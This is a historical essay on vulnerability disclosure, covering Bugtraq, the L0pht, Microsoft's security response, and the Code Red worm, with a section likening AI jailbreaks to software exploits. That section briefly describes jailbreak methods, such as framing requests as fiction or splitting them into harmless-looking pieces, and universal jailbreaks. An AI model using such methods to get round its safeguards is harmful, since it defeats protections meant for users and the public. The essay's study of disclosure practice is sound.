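# Full Disclosure and Vendor Security: From Software Bugs to AI Jailbreaks

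## What disclosure means, for software flaws and for jailbreaks

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a software security flaw. The person who finds the flaw may tell the company that makes the software, the people who run it, or the whole world. Programmers have argued since the 1980s about who should be told first and how much to reveal. Supporters of full disclosure want every detail published as early as possible, whether or not a fix exists. They have long claimed that this practice forced software companies to take security seriously. People who find jailbreaks, which are ways around an AI model's safeguards, now face the same choice, and some publish what they find.

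### One bug and four choices

Suppose a company sells a booking program to medical clinics. A patient logs in, opens her appointment and notices that the web address ends in 1041. She changes it to 1042 and sees a stranger's appointment, with his name and the reason for his visit. The program checks that she is logged in, but not that the appointment is hers.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software's security rules should prevent. If she writes a ten-line script that counts up from 1 and saves every page, she has an exploit, which is working code or instructions that use the flaw. The company (the "vendor") can fix the program by adding a line that compares the record's owner with the person logged in. When it sends that change to the clinics, the change is called a patch. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken reports of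 flaws since 1988, distinguishes the product from its instances, the individual copies in use. A patch fixes the product, but each clinic's copy stays vulnerable until someone there installs it.

The patient now has four options. She can keep quiet, write to the vendor and leave the timing to them, write to the vendor and say she will publish on a certain date whether or not the flaw is fixed, or post everything immediately, including the script. The second and third options are coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes later, on an agreed date or at a deadline. The quiet period in between is called an embargo. Vendors used to call a stricter form of this practice "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* treats the two terms as one practice and rejects "responsible disclosure" as too vague, because it leads people to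 argue about who is good and who is bad. The patient could also disclose only part of what she knows, by warning clinics that the program leaks records without revealing the trick with the address.

Schneier (2001), a cryptographer who had founded a security company and favoured publication, offers a useful way to compare these choices in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He describes the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. It starts near zero, rises when someone finds the flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people use it. It falls after the patch, but never back to zero, because many people do not install patches. The goal is to keep the area under the curve small. Schneier calls this area, ∫ D(t) dt, where D(t) is the danger at time t, the window of exposure. Keeping a flaw secret is meant to keep the curve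 low, whereas publishing it raises the curve in the hope of shortening it.

Whether posting or silence gives the smaller area depends on whether somebody else already has the flaw or soon will, and on whether the vendor would fix it without pressure. The finder usually doesn't know either. If no other patient ever edits the address and the vendor ships a patch within two weeks, posting the script tonight does only harm. But if thieves have been copying records since the spring and nobody at the vendor reads the mail, her silence mostly helps the thieves.

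Flaws reported privately can go unpatched for months. *Full Disclosure* (Martin, 2000) describes a 1998 case in which RepSec, a small security company, found flaws in Sun Microsystems' Solaris operating system and proposed to publish them after two weeks. Sun asked for at least a month. RepSec agreed and ended up waiting more than two months, until one of its customers lost patience and posted the details to Bugtraq, an open mailing list. Sun released a patch within days. Martin, a former RepSec employee, concludes that a firm date would have produced the patch much sooner. That may be right, but Sun had already been working on the problem for two months when the details were posted, and the patch may have been nearly ready.

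### How reports travelled before the open lists

Before the 1990s, most people who knew about software flaws told only people they trusted. McElhaney (1985), in *security mail list*, announced a closed list for administrators of Unix systems, which then ran many university and research computers. About 120 people had asked to join, and McElhaney wanted the chief administrator of each applicant's machine to vouch for them. By 1989 Neil Gorsuch was running a larger list, which members called Zardoz after his computer. Gorsuch (1989), in *Security mailing list*, wrote that its purpose was to warn administrators of serious dangers before these became common knowledge. The list was a compromise, because he disliked relying on secrecy to keep systems safe but also refused to publish break-in methods as soon as they appeared. He turned away applicants who could prove only that they controlled some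 workstation in a university basement, since workstations were so easy to break into.

Even members of the Zardoz list disagreed about how much to tell one another. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a security firm's timeline that relies here on a 1997 book about hackers, some thought the list was useful only if posts explained exactly how to exploit a hole, while others feared what would happen if such posts leaked. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* describes hackers' own forums in the 1980s, dial-in bulletin boards where they swapped ways into other people's computers and some administrators quietly read along.

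In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread through many research and defence computers. The emergency led to the creation of CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team, which Communications of the ACM dates to 14 November, after a memo to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (1988) announced in December that the team would respond to emergencies and serve as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Its coordination centre was at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. By early 1990, according to Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's magazine, the centre answered calls at any hour, had more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research, and passed what it learned to vendors as well as users.

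Someone who found a software flaw reported it to CERT/CC, whose staff checked the claim, alerted the vendor, and published once a fix existed. Schneier argues that vendors had no reason to hurry, since nobody would publish before they had finished. He writes that many flaws stayed unfixed for years while some vendors threatened or smeared the people who found them. CERT/CC set itself a 45-day limit in 2000. In the 1999 article *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch, a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, adds that attackers often had exploits for months or years before any honest finder contacted the vendor.

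Neither man gives a count, and both had a stake in open publication, but the secrecy itself is easy to document. The blog post *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, by flyingpenguin, points to official notices from January 1990 that named a vulnerable product but gave no details of the flaw. The post also includes a December 1994 defence of withholding details, by someone who had reported a flaw in one company's Unix to CERT. The company had already issued a fix, but he still wanted the details held back because other vendors' versions might have the same hole and administrators in remote places had not yet heard about it. His argument is good, but it depends on the other vendors using the delay to fix their own versions.

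The *Bridge* article also reports that most of the incidents CERT/CC handled in its first year or so came from lax password policies and from sites that had not applied available fixes. Faster patches from vendors would have done little for those sites.

### Why would a vendor care?

If the patient in the clinics example posts everything tonight, the vendor may do something it would not have done after receiving a private letter. There are four plausible mechanisms for this, and they leave different evidence.

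According to CERT/CC, full disclosure rests on the belief that customers who know about a flaw can press the vendor to fix it and choose better products next time. Strong evidence of such pressure would include cancelled contracts, a fall in market share that rivals did not suffer, or messages between managers about lost orders. Angry letters and advice to switch products are weaker evidence. Schneier points out that Gartner analysts were telling companies to abandon IIS, Microsoft's web server, because of its flaws, but that doesn't show how many did. Schneier himself has little faith in customer pressure. In the same essay, he writes that vendors have no market incentive to take security seriously, and that until the law makes them liable for bad software, publication is the only way to put pressure on them.

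Publishing a flaw may push a vendor to act by enabling attacks. Criminals use the published details to break into systems, and the vendor can no longer call the flaw theoretical. This is the least comfortable route, because it depends on people being harmed. In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, argued against full disclosure by naming five pieces of malicious code, including Code Red and Nimda, whose makers had followed researchers' published demonstrations. If this route matters, the attack code should match the published details, and the vendor should change its conduct little until after the attack. It would also help to know how the vendor responds to attacks through unpublished flaws. If it responds just as strongly, attacks are what prompt it to act, and publication is only one way of causing them. Rauch describes a case that this route doesn't easily explain.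 Someone had recently released a flaw in IIS together with an exploit, and by his account few of the millions of vulnerable machines were attacked, yet patches came quickly. Fear of attack may have been enough, or something else may have made Microsoft act quickly.

Press coverage, and investors' reactions to it, could be what pushes vendors to fix disclosed flaws. Schneier says vendors rushed to patch publicised flaws so that they could put out press releases about how fast they had been. Goerzen and Coleman show that some hacker groups deliberately courted reporters, but that this achieved little at first because vendors denied responsibility and blamed the hackers. A fair test would compare how quickly vendors patch flaws of similar severity with and without news coverage. If they hurry only when newspapers cover a flaw, publication on a specialist list has little effect by itself. Evidence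 of investor pressure would be a fall in the vendor's share price on the day of disclosure, beyond the market's own movement, followed by some sign that the fall concerned management.

Finally, governments may pass laws, change what they buy or open an inquiry. Government action is usually better documented, because hearings and statutes often include reasons, and one can check whether vendors changed their practices before or after the rule. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires suppliers to maintain a policy for receiving reports. Such a rule plainly changes conduct, but it takes separate evidence to show that outsiders' publications brought it about. Governments can also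 discourage disclosure. Schneier reports that in 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption but withheld it because he feared prosecution under American copyright law, and Intel called the break theoretical.

### What counts as a change

People on both sides of this debate tend to say that publication "works" or "doesn't work" without saying what it is supposed to achieve. It could have at least three different results.

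The narrowest result of disclosure is a faster fix for one flaw, so the booking program gets its missing line of code on Friday instead of in the autumn. A broader result is a standing process, in which the vendor publishes an address for reports, has staff who answer within days, and tells finders what to expect. The most ambitious result is safer design. The vendor rebuilds the program so that no page can load a record without checking its owner, which prevents future bugs of this kind. CERT/CC places secure development and patching at opposite ends of one process. Under the 2026 guidance, vendors should connect them by searching for other flaws of the same class whenever a report arrives and by telling senior managers when a class keeps coming back.

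A vendor can deliver one of these without the others. Sun patched the 1998 flaws within days of the leak but then, Martin writes, went back to long delays on RepSec's later reports. The leak may have prompted the quick patch, but it didn't make Sun's process any faster.

Of the benefits claimed for disclosure, safer design has the weakest evidence. Rauch claimed in 1999 that open discussion had taught programmers to avoid buffer overruns, in which a program copies in more data than it has set aside room for and overwrites neighbouring memory. He said new exploits had fallen from ten a week to "a trickle", but gave no data. In 2001 Schneier, who also supported full disclosure, credited it with getting an industry that had ignored flaws to fix them quickly. But he thought only "a few companies" were trying to remove flaws before release, and he complained that each new Microsoft operating system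 had more of them than the last. So even by a supporter's account, the quick repairs that publication had brought about by 2001 had not made software much better.

### Jailbreaks

AI developers want their models to help with most requests and to refuse some, such as those for instructions to make a nerve agent. They train a model on examples and ratings of good and bad answers until it tends to refuse such requests. Many also run safety classifiers, separate AI systems that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

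A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A user might present the request as dialogue for a novel, or split it into pieces that each look harmless. Some jailbreaks get only one answer on one subject, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests, so its user doesn't have to start again for each question. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "universal" differently, to describe a flaw that affects many developers' systems at once. A jailbreak can be universal in one sense but not the other.

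The vocabulary of software flaws applies fairly well to jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues, who propose a common form for reporting AI flaws, define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a safety or security policy, which is close to CERT/CC's wording for a vulnerability. The jailbreak prompt corresponds to the exploit, and it is often plain text, so using one may take no more skill than copying and pasting. The comparison is weakest for patches, because a developer can rarely fix a jailbreak by adding one missing line. The finder has the same four choices as the patient. Many finders already choose to publish. Longpre and colleagues observe that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, which they blame partly on reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find.

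The history of software offers some evidence on whether those posts do any good, but it doesn't settle the question. Researchers began to publish flaws openly in the 1990s, and vendors became more responsive over the following decade. But in those same years the internet was growing enormously, worms were doing expensive damage, and the US government had begun to worry about attacks on critical networks. Any of these could have made a company like Microsoft more responsive without public disclosure. Did publication cause the change in software, and if so, does it affect the companies that build AI models in the same way?

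## Bugtraq, the hacker groups and Microsoft, 1993 to 2000

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq on 5 November 1993 as a mailing list about security flaws, open to anyone. Accounts of its founding differ. The best documented is in Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, a short version of their history of hackers in the 1990s. It quotes from Chasin's welcome message and names no other founder. The founding date it gives also fits a notice by Myers (1994), *WWW Bugtraq Archive*, which lists digests of the messages going back to 16 November 1993.

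Chasin wrote in his welcome message that the list was for "defining, recognizing, and preventing use of security holes and risks", not for breaking into systems. But he let members post as much detail as they liked, and at first nobody checked their messages before they went out. The hacker Peter Shipley wrote the first archived post under the title of an advisory that CERT had just issued. Brian Bartholomew, a mathematician at the University of Florida, thanked him for leaving out the "legal noise" and giving exactly the information he wanted, which CERT usually withheld.

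Chasin began moderating the list on 5 June 1995 because of what he called a ridiculous amount of noise, and said he would stop if the traffic improved. Moderation later also kept out stolen credit card numbers and exploit code with hidden malicious functions. Elias Levy, who posted as Aleph One, took over as moderator, and his rules were milder than the list's reputation suggested. If a vendor was making an honest effort to fix a flaw, he preferred finders to stay quiet until the patch was ready and then publish the patch and the details together. He wanted the details published even then because attackers could work out the flaw by studying the patch, so secrecy would keep only defenders from understanding it. Administrators also needed the details to check that the patch worked.

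NASA staff, university administrators, hackers and vendors' own programmers all read Bugtraq, so a post reached attackers, defenders and the people who could write a fix at the same time. Private reports often led to no fix. In *full disclosure and vendor education*, a member who posted as Antonomasia (1999) described a typical exchange, in which a customer reports a flaw that lets outsiders overwrite a program's memory and the supplier replies that it knows of no security issues with its industry-leading product. Antonomasia valued the list's archive as something to show such suppliers. He also accepted the computer scientist Gene Spafford's objection that the public should not learn of a dangerous bug before the supplier does.

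### Pwdump and the System Key

Windows NT was Microsoft's operating system for business servers and office machines. By early 1997, its flaws took up so much of Bugtraq that Russ Cooper, a security consultant, set up a separate list for them. In *Announcing the NTBugTraq mailing list*, Cooper (1997) asked members to report flaws they had encountered themselves and could reproduce. In *Repeat announcement of the NTBugTraq mailing list*, Cooper (1997) counted more than 1,300 members when the list went live on 13 March.

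Later that month Jeremy Allison, a programmer at Cygnus Solutions, released a tool called pwdump. NT stored only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that a computer can easily calculate from the password but can't easily reverse. Pwdump copied all the hashes on a machine into a file. Anyone with that file could run a dictionary attack, which hashes common words and looks for matches.

In *'Utility tool' can crack user passwords* (Lange, 1997), a report for the trade paper EE Times, Allison said that NT made such an attack very easy because it used no salt. Salt is a random value that a system mixes into each password before hashing it, so that two people who pick the same password get different hashes. Without salt, an attacker can hash each dictionary word once and check the result against every account, instead of repeating the work for each one.

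Mike Nash, who ran marketing for NT Server at Microsoft, admitted to Lange that someone could get at passwords this way, but stressed that it took administrator rights. In another statement, which Goerzen and Coleman quote, the company denied that this was a security flaw in NT and told customers to protect their administrator accounts. Microsoft had a point, since a person with administrator rights already controls the machine. But Yobie Benjamin, Allison's co-author, answered that an intruder could get round the need for administrator rights by e-mailing a disguised program to somebody on the network. When double-clicked, the program would collect the passwords and mail them back.

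On 2 May, about a month after Lange's article, Aleph One (1997), in *Windows NT 4.0 SAM hotfix*, forwarded to Bugtraq Microsoft's notice of a fix. Microsoft now "confirmed this to be a problem". The fix, called System Key, encrypted the stored hashes, so that copying them was no longer enough. Administrators could keep the master key on the machine in disguised form, or have somebody supply it at every start, from a floppy disk or as a typed password. Microsoft described the last two options as the strongest protection, but a server that used either could not restart unattended. Microsoft had not finished testing the fix and advised most customers to wait for the next service pack, its periodic bundle of fixes, though the encryption would still be optional then.

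Publication very probably prompted this fix. Microsoft had denied the problem only weeks earlier, and System Key was aimed at exactly what pwdump did. But even with System Key, NT still hashed passwords without salt.

Another case from the same spring shows how Microsoft handled reports before it had a system for them. On Friday 18 April 1997, a company called MWC announced a flaw it named RedButton, in an alert that Aleph One (1997), in *[NTSEC] ALERT*, relayed to Bugtraq. The flaw let a remote user reach parts of an NT machine's files and settings without permission, and MWC offered a downloadable program that demonstrated it. By Saturday night, Aleph One (1997), *BUILT-IN ANONYMOUS USER BACK DOOR*, had forwarded a summary from another firm, Internet Security Systems, to the list. On Monday morning Surprenant (1997), in *Re*, replied from a Microsoft address and suggested disconnecting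 NT's file-sharing service from the internet as a workaround. He credited the idea to Saturday's post and warned that it would not suit everyone. To judge by his signature, he worked on internal systems at Softimage, a Microsoft subsidiary that made animation software. The reply was useful and came within three days, but it came from an employee who happened to read the list.

### L0phtCrack, Back Orifice and the press

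Pwdump only extracted the hashes. Chris Goggans, a security engineer, had predicted in Lange's article that within a week somebody would write a program to crack them. It took eleven days, until 11 April, when Mudge (1997) announced L0phtCrack in *L0pht Advisory*. The program took the file of hashes and recovered the passwords. Mudge was Peiter Zatko, the best-known member of the L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston. The group's stated purpose was to help administrators recover lost passwords.

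The L0pht also wanted publicity, and the trade press readily supplied it. CMP Media, the publisher of EE Times, promoted the paper's story with a press release, *Boston Hackers Post on Web Site Easy-to-Use Program They Claim Can Steal* (1997), in which a hacker said the group aimed to "blow Microsoft out of the water". Microsoft officials had told the paper that they didn't yet know the program well enough. In *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security* (Lange, 1997), Mudge said that anyone with an NT network connected to the internet was "in deep trouble".

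Version 1.5 followed in July and could crack passwords from recorded network logins. When a user logs in to a remote NT server, the server sends a random challenge and the user's machine returns an answer calculated from the password hash. An eavesdropper who records both can test guesses at leisure. L0pht (1997) told Bugtraq that Microsoft now had a "fix" based on the group's work, doubted that the company would give proper credit, and knew of no site that could install the fix widely. Mudge's *L0phtcrack 1.5 Lanman / NT password hash cracker* (1997), an annotated copy of the release, explains that the fix turned off an old login method, LAN Manager, which machines running Windows 95 and Windows 3.11 still needed. Customers therefore had to choose between safer logins and keeping their older computers on the network. No quick patch could remove that choice, because the weakness came from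 Microsoft's decision to keep new systems compatible with old ones.

That month the two sides also met in person. At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, a hacker called Hobbit listed problems in Microsoft's products. Paul Leach, Microsoft's director of NT architecture, interrupted from the audience to say that Hobbit was wrong about an encryption mechanism. Microsoft staff then took Hobbit, Mudge and Benjamin to dinner. Carl Karanan, the marketing director for NT, told EE Times that "the hackers do a service" and that Microsoft was listening. Benjamin thought the dinner was a good first effort. Mudge said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes, and had the impression that the Microsoft people "were forced to come here".

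By 24 July he had posted to Bugtraq again, in a message titled "Windows NT rantings from the L0pht". In it L0pht (1997) mocked a magazine article's estimate that breaking an NT password would take about 5,000 years. Mudge wrote that, by that estimate, companies could ask their staff to choose a new password every 2,500 years. The following February, Mudge (1998) posted the next major version to both Bugtraq and NTBugtraq in *Yup we came out with l0phtCrack v2.0*.

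In 1998 the Cult of the Dead Cow, another hacker group with some of the same members, released Back Orifice, a program that let its user control a Windows machine remotely, with or without the owner's consent. Back Orifice 2000, released in 1999, also ran on NT. It encrypted its traffic, accepted plug-ins, and came with its source code, so anyone could extend it. Both programs made good news stories, but Microsoft could not easily answer them with a patch. An attacker first had to get the program onto the victim's machine, for instance by disguising it, and after that it did roughly what a legitimate remote-control product does. It exposed a weakness in Windows 95 and 98, which let any program a user ran take over the whole computer, and Microsoft could fix that only by changing how Windows worked.

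Microsoft blamed the hackers. The Cult answered a Microsoft press release with what it called a morality alert. Goerzen and Coleman quote a passage in which a member called Deth Veggie wrote that Microsoft would love customers to think "that we're the bad guys", and that the public could decide who the bad guys were.

### Where Microsoft's response center came from

Microsoft received reports of flaws faster than its product teams could deal with them. George Stathakopoulos joined the original Internet Explorer team in 1995 and later ran security engineering at the company. He told Roberts (2005), in *Microsofts Blue Hat Shows Its Serious About Security*, that his colleagues often mishandled reports in the late 1990s because they didn't know what to do with them. He remembered looking at one bug and insisting that the program had to work that way. At Black Hat in those years, a speaker infuriated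 him by joking about Microsoft while demonstrating holes in its products. A few hours later, he asked a colleague how they could have missed those holes.

Microsoft had begun to organise its replies by the summer of 1998. On 29 July, Microsoft's *E-mail security issue affects Outlook 98* (1998) urged customers to install a patch for its mail programs and said that the company was looking for variants the patch might not block. It also directed them to a security website and a notification list that anyone could join, and Microsoft had informed CERT. On 18 August a "Microsoft Product Security Response Team" sent a bulletin about a flaw in Internet Explorer from secure@microsoft.com, so the company had a response team and a reporting address by then at the latest. In that bulletin Microsoft (1998) named the researcher Georgi Guninski and NTBugtraq as having reported the flaw. In October Microsoft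 (1998) thanked Juan Carlos Garcia Cuartango of Spain by name in another bulletin, fifteen months after Mudge had doubted that the company would ever credit outsiders.

Many finders still didn't know how to report bugs to Microsoft, and some had recently said so on Bugtraq. On 27 April 1999 Paul Leach, who had interrupted Hobbit, replied there that reports should go to secure@microsoft.com. His post, *MS security bugs* (Leach, 1999), included the automatic reply they would receive, which asked for a full description, the steps needed to reproduce the problem, and a way to contact the finder. Anyone who had guessed the more obvious address, security@microsoft.com, would have reached the people responsible for physical security. Microsoft (2006) later explained that the address had been theirs since the company began to use e-mail.

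Steve Lipner joined Microsoft in 1999, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Steven Lipner*, and then took over the team. He recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that it consisted of himself and one other person. They renamed it the Security Response Center in 2000 and had five or six staff by that summer. In January 2000 Microsoft announced that it was "relaunching" the center and promised to respond to every report within 24 hours. The center would work with product teams on each fix and then tell customers about it.

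In its announcement, Microsoft (2000) gave the growth of the internet as its reason. Lipner said that companies' networks had once been isolated, but now somebody on the other side of the world could attack them, and the "bad guys" could easily trade tools. The announcement didn't mention Bugtraq, the L0pht or Back Orifice, but Microsoft had little reason to credit its critics, so the omission doesn't show whether they influenced it. Microsoft also had a product to sell, Windows 2000, which was about to ship and which Scott Culp called "the down payment on our security vision" in the announcement.

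Outsiders found the flaws that the response team worked on, and Leach posted the reporting address because people on a public list had complained. It is harder to show that publication had an effect beyond that of the growing number of reports. The best evidence comes from eEye, a young Californian security company. In June 1999 it told Microsoft about a severe flaw in IIS and said that it would publish in a week. This was a year before RFPolicy, a hacker's published rules for such deadlines. Microsoft wanted more time, but eEye published on schedule. Firas Bushnaq of eEye said a few months later that Microsoft now answered in hours instead of days, and that somebody "must have sent an internal memo". Bushnaq had an interest in believing that his company's firmness had worked, but he was describing how Microsoft treated his later reports, so the effect lasted longer than one patch.

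The lists also had some influence over the bulletins. In June 1999 Microsoft released a bulletin about a flaw its own staff had found, and left out details. Cooper (1999) wrote in *Re* that he had the company on the phone within ten minutes. He argued that it must publish enough for others to recognise an attack, and Microsoft told him it would discuss the matter. In June 2000 several Bugtraq members complained that Microsoft had ignored their reports. The Microsoft Security Response Center replied in *Reporting Security Issues to Microsoft* (2000) that it answered every e-mail and had found no record of most of these reports. It suspected that the finders had written to other Microsoft addresses. It may have been right, but reports were still going astray two years after the reporting address opened.

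### Who could reprint a bulletin

By the end of 2000 Microsoft was publishing so much about its own flaws that it got into a dispute with Bugtraq over who could reprint it. Until then, subscribers could read the company's full bulletins on the list. In December Microsoft cut the e-mailed bulletins to a short summary with a link to its website, and used its copyright to stop security lists from reprinting the full text. The company said it wanted one central place for bulletins and patches. Levy replied that no other vendor had ever used copyright to stop people from passing on its advisories.

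According to The Register's *Compromise sought in Windows bug copyright saga*, he then asked the list's 38,000 subscribers to support him in insisting on full information, and they overwhelmingly did. Some readers also disliked the small hidden images on Microsoft's web pages, which let the company record who visited. On 21 December, Microsoft Security Response Center (2000) told Bugtraq it was revising the e-mail and the bulletin, posted samples, and asked for comments.

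Levy also directed his complaint at @stake, a security company that, like Microsoft, had shortened its notices and was now sending Bugtraq's readers elsewhere for the details. Earlier that year, @stake had merged with the L0pht, Mudge's group, which had made its name by posting everything to Bugtraq.

### Standing, jobs and security

The main history of this period is Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats*, which the research institute Data & Society published in 2022. They argue that hackers gained professional standing in the 1990s in two ways. Hackers and other technologists developed a practice of publishing flaws openly, which made hackers' skills look useful to the public. Hackers also changed their image through stunts, friendly reporters and the language of black, white and grey hats, which sorted them by how far they were willing to break the law. *Wearing Many Hats* draws on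 dozens of interviews and on archives such as Bugtraq's.

There is strong evidence that the hackers had gained standing. In 1998 seven members of the L0pht testified before a US Senate committee, and in 2000 investors were funding a security firm that advertised its hackers. The consultant Adam Shostack, who was present for much of this, wrote in *Wearing Many Hats*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that Goerzen and Coleman had done a great job of capturing the history. He corrected only their claim that other communities took up the issues of surveillance and the targeting of activists later. He remembered the cypherpunks, privacy activists who overlapped with the hackers, working on both in the mid-1990s.

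Goerzen and Coleman also credit these campaigns with changing Microsoft, but the evidence for this is thinner. They write that the attacks damaged the company's reputation and eventually "coaxed" change, but the changes they name date mostly from 2002 and later, after much else had happened. Based on their interviews, they also report that Microsoft stonewalled its critics and failed to fix the flaws. However, Bugtraq's archive shows that Microsoft's System Key fix was out about a month after the news of pwdump. The hackers had reason to remember the denial better than the patch, though the patch was optional and left many problems unfixed.

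Some people at the time thought the campaigns had produced attention and careers but little security. A writer in Hacker's Digest (2002) looked back fondly on the L0pht and similar groups, who had published complete details with working code, but concluded that vendors had learned mainly to spend money on convincing the public that they cared. Marcus Ranum, who had built early commercial firewalls, had less sympathy for the hackers. Ranum (2000) complained that the industry had at first treated break-ins as fun-loving hijinks, and he expected hackers to respond by flooding his mailbox and attacking his website. The tools also did harm, or at least made it easier. In Lange's article, Goggans said that pwdump had made NT less safe.

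The defenders of disclosure replied that publicity got security funded. InfoWorld's *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* reported that administrators used published flaws to persuade their managers to take security seriously. In an October 2000 interview, kept in the University of Fribourg's archive of hacker history, Levy said that vendors will take security seriously only when their customers do. If he was right, publicity was necessary and it's unfair to count it against the hackers. But there is little sign that customers acted on what they read. Lange reported that unit sales of NT Server had grown 85 percent in 1996, as NT was moving into the mainstream. That growth could also explain everything that followed, because a more widely used product attracts more hackers and needs more support staff, whatever anyone publishes.

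By the end of 2000, publication had brought faster fixes for particular flaws, though some fixes were partial and others did not help customers with older machines. Microsoft also had a standing process, with an address, a team, numbered bulletins and credit for finders. Outsiders had good reason to call that process weak. Marc Maiffret, who co-founded eEye, recalled in 2005 that five years earlier he had to explain to Microsoft what a buffer overflow was. Most of the industry lacked even a process like this. Many vendors still had no e-mail address for reports in 2002, according to an account of the later Full Disclosure list that the University of Fribourg archive quotes.

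Microsoft had barely begun to design safer software. Webster (2000), in *SRO*, counted 16 security alerts from the company in the eight weeks before late January. Culp was then calling Windows 2000 the most secure system Microsoft had ever shipped. Lipner told the programmers' website DevX that the company set up a Secure Windows Initiative at about that time. It began with two or three people, who were to review all the code in Windows for security bugs and ask the product teams to fix them. Lipner later called this "a completely naive approach".

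## The worms of 2001 and Microsoft's security programmes

Despite Microsoft's early code reviews, outsiders kept finding serious flaws in its web server, IIS, throughout the spring of 2001. *IIS Vulnerability Compromises NT4 W2K Systems* (Bekke, 2001) listed several. On 14 May the security firm NSFocus disclosed one that let an attacker run commands on the server, and Microsoft's patch for it also rolled up 22 fixes for IIS 4.0 and 16 for IIS 5.0. On 18 June eEye, the Californian company that had held Microsoft to a one-week deadline in 1999, disclosed another. It was the fourth time eEye had found a way to take complete control of an IIS server remotely. Within a month somebody had built a worm that exploited this flaw.

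### Code Red, day by day

eEye found the flaw by running a program that sends a server malformed input. After a few hours the test server died. The fault lay in the part of IIS that handled search queries, which copied text from a web address into memory without checking its length. Microsoft's *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001) lists what made it so dangerous. Windows 2000 Server installed the faulty component by default, and an attacker could reach it even when the search service was off. The overrun also happened before the program checked whether the visitor had any right to make the request.

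According to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*, eEye told Microsoft about the flaw in May and waited for the patch. A message on the Information Security News list, citing Maiffret, adds that eEye had planned to publish a week earlier but held back when Microsoft found a problem with the patch. Both companies published on 18 June, and Microsoft thanked eEye for its help. eEye's advisory linked to Microsoft's bulletin of the same date, so this was coordinated disclosure, with a patch available at publication. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002), the standard study of the worm, mistakenly dates the patch to 26 June, which would mean that eEye exposed customers for eight days.

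The controversy was about how much eEye revealed. Maiffret (2001), in *All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow*, described the kind of request that triggered the flaw, why it was awkward to exploit, and how his colleagues had got round this. He promised to release "within the next few days" a demonstration exploit that could only write a file. eEye said it would never release a more dangerous version, which it had given to Microsoft. The next day CERT warned administrators that enough technical detail was public for someone to create an exploit.

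Greene (2001) reported in *IIS buffer-overrun attack has been scripted* that a Japanese enthusiast calling himself HighSpeed Junkie had released a working attack on 21 June, and that it reached a Windows security mailing list on 27 June.

The worm appeared on 12 July. Each infected server generated a list of internet addresses and tried to infect every machine on it. Because of a programming mistake, every copy started its random-number generator from the same value, so all of them worked through the same list and the worm spread slowly. Maiffret and his colleague Ryan Permeh stayed up analysing it. In Maiffret (2001), *Initial analysis of the .ida "Code Red" Worm*, they named it partly after the soft drink that had kept them awake.

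On 19 July a corrected version of the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Moore and colleagues found that its growth roughly followed a standard epidemic model, da/dt = Ka(1 − a), where a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and K is the rate at which one infected machine finds new victims. They estimated K at about 1.6 an hour, so the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 26 minutes at first. Few administrators could have reacted in time. The worm infected some machines while their owners were installing the patch.

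At midnight the worm switched to flooding the White House website with traffic. The White House avoided the attack by changing the site's IP address. The worm started spreading again on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines that day. On 4 August somebody released Code Red II, a different worm that exploited the same flaw and left a back door in every server it infected.

*Information Security* (Rhodes, 2001), testimony to Congress by the chief technologist of the General Accounting Office, relayed reports that the worms had delayed FedEx deliveries, hit Microsoft's Hotmail service and led the Defense Department to shut its public websites briefly. It put the cost at over $2.4 billion. That estimate and the $2.6 billion in the Moore study both came from the research firm Computer Economics. Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation called an earlier figure from the firm "total hype".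 The disruption was plainly large, but the cost estimates are doubtful.

### Did eEye make the worm possible?

Smith (2001) argued in *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?* that even if Computer Economics had overestimated the damage by a factor of a hundred, it would still come to $20 million, and he blamed eEye for it. He wrote that eEye could have given the details to Microsoft alone and told everyone else only that the flaw existed and where to find the patch.

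Maiffret answered on Bugtraq the same day. He claimed that Code Red was an almost identical copy of a worm from April, which had attacked a different, unpublished IIS flaw. Microsoft had fixed that flaw silently, so the makers of intrusion detectors never learned what to look for. Whoever wrote Code Red therefore already knew how to write such a worm. Maiffret added that HighSpeed Junkie's exploit used a better technique than anything in eEye's advisory. In any case, skilled attackers could find a flaw by comparing the files in a Microsoft patch with the files they replaced.

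The last point is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on eEye's honesty. But working backwards from a patch takes time and skill, and eEye had saved attackers some of both. The exploit appeared three days after the advisory, but the patch came out on the same day as the advisory, so the dates don't show which of them HighSpeed Junkie used. Maiffret was defending his company when he described the resemblance to the April worm, and nobody seems to have independently checked it. If he was right, Microsoft responded to an attack through an unpublished flaw by fixing the flaw without telling anyone.

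His defence also omits that by 4 July Maiffret, eEye's co-founder, had himself forwarded HighSpeed Junkie's exploit to a list for security testers. The code was already public, and the list's readers had legitimate uses for it. But on 7 July, five days before the worm appeared, he helped them run it by telling them that it worked once they had adjusted it for American versions of Windows.

### Culp's case against "information anarchy"

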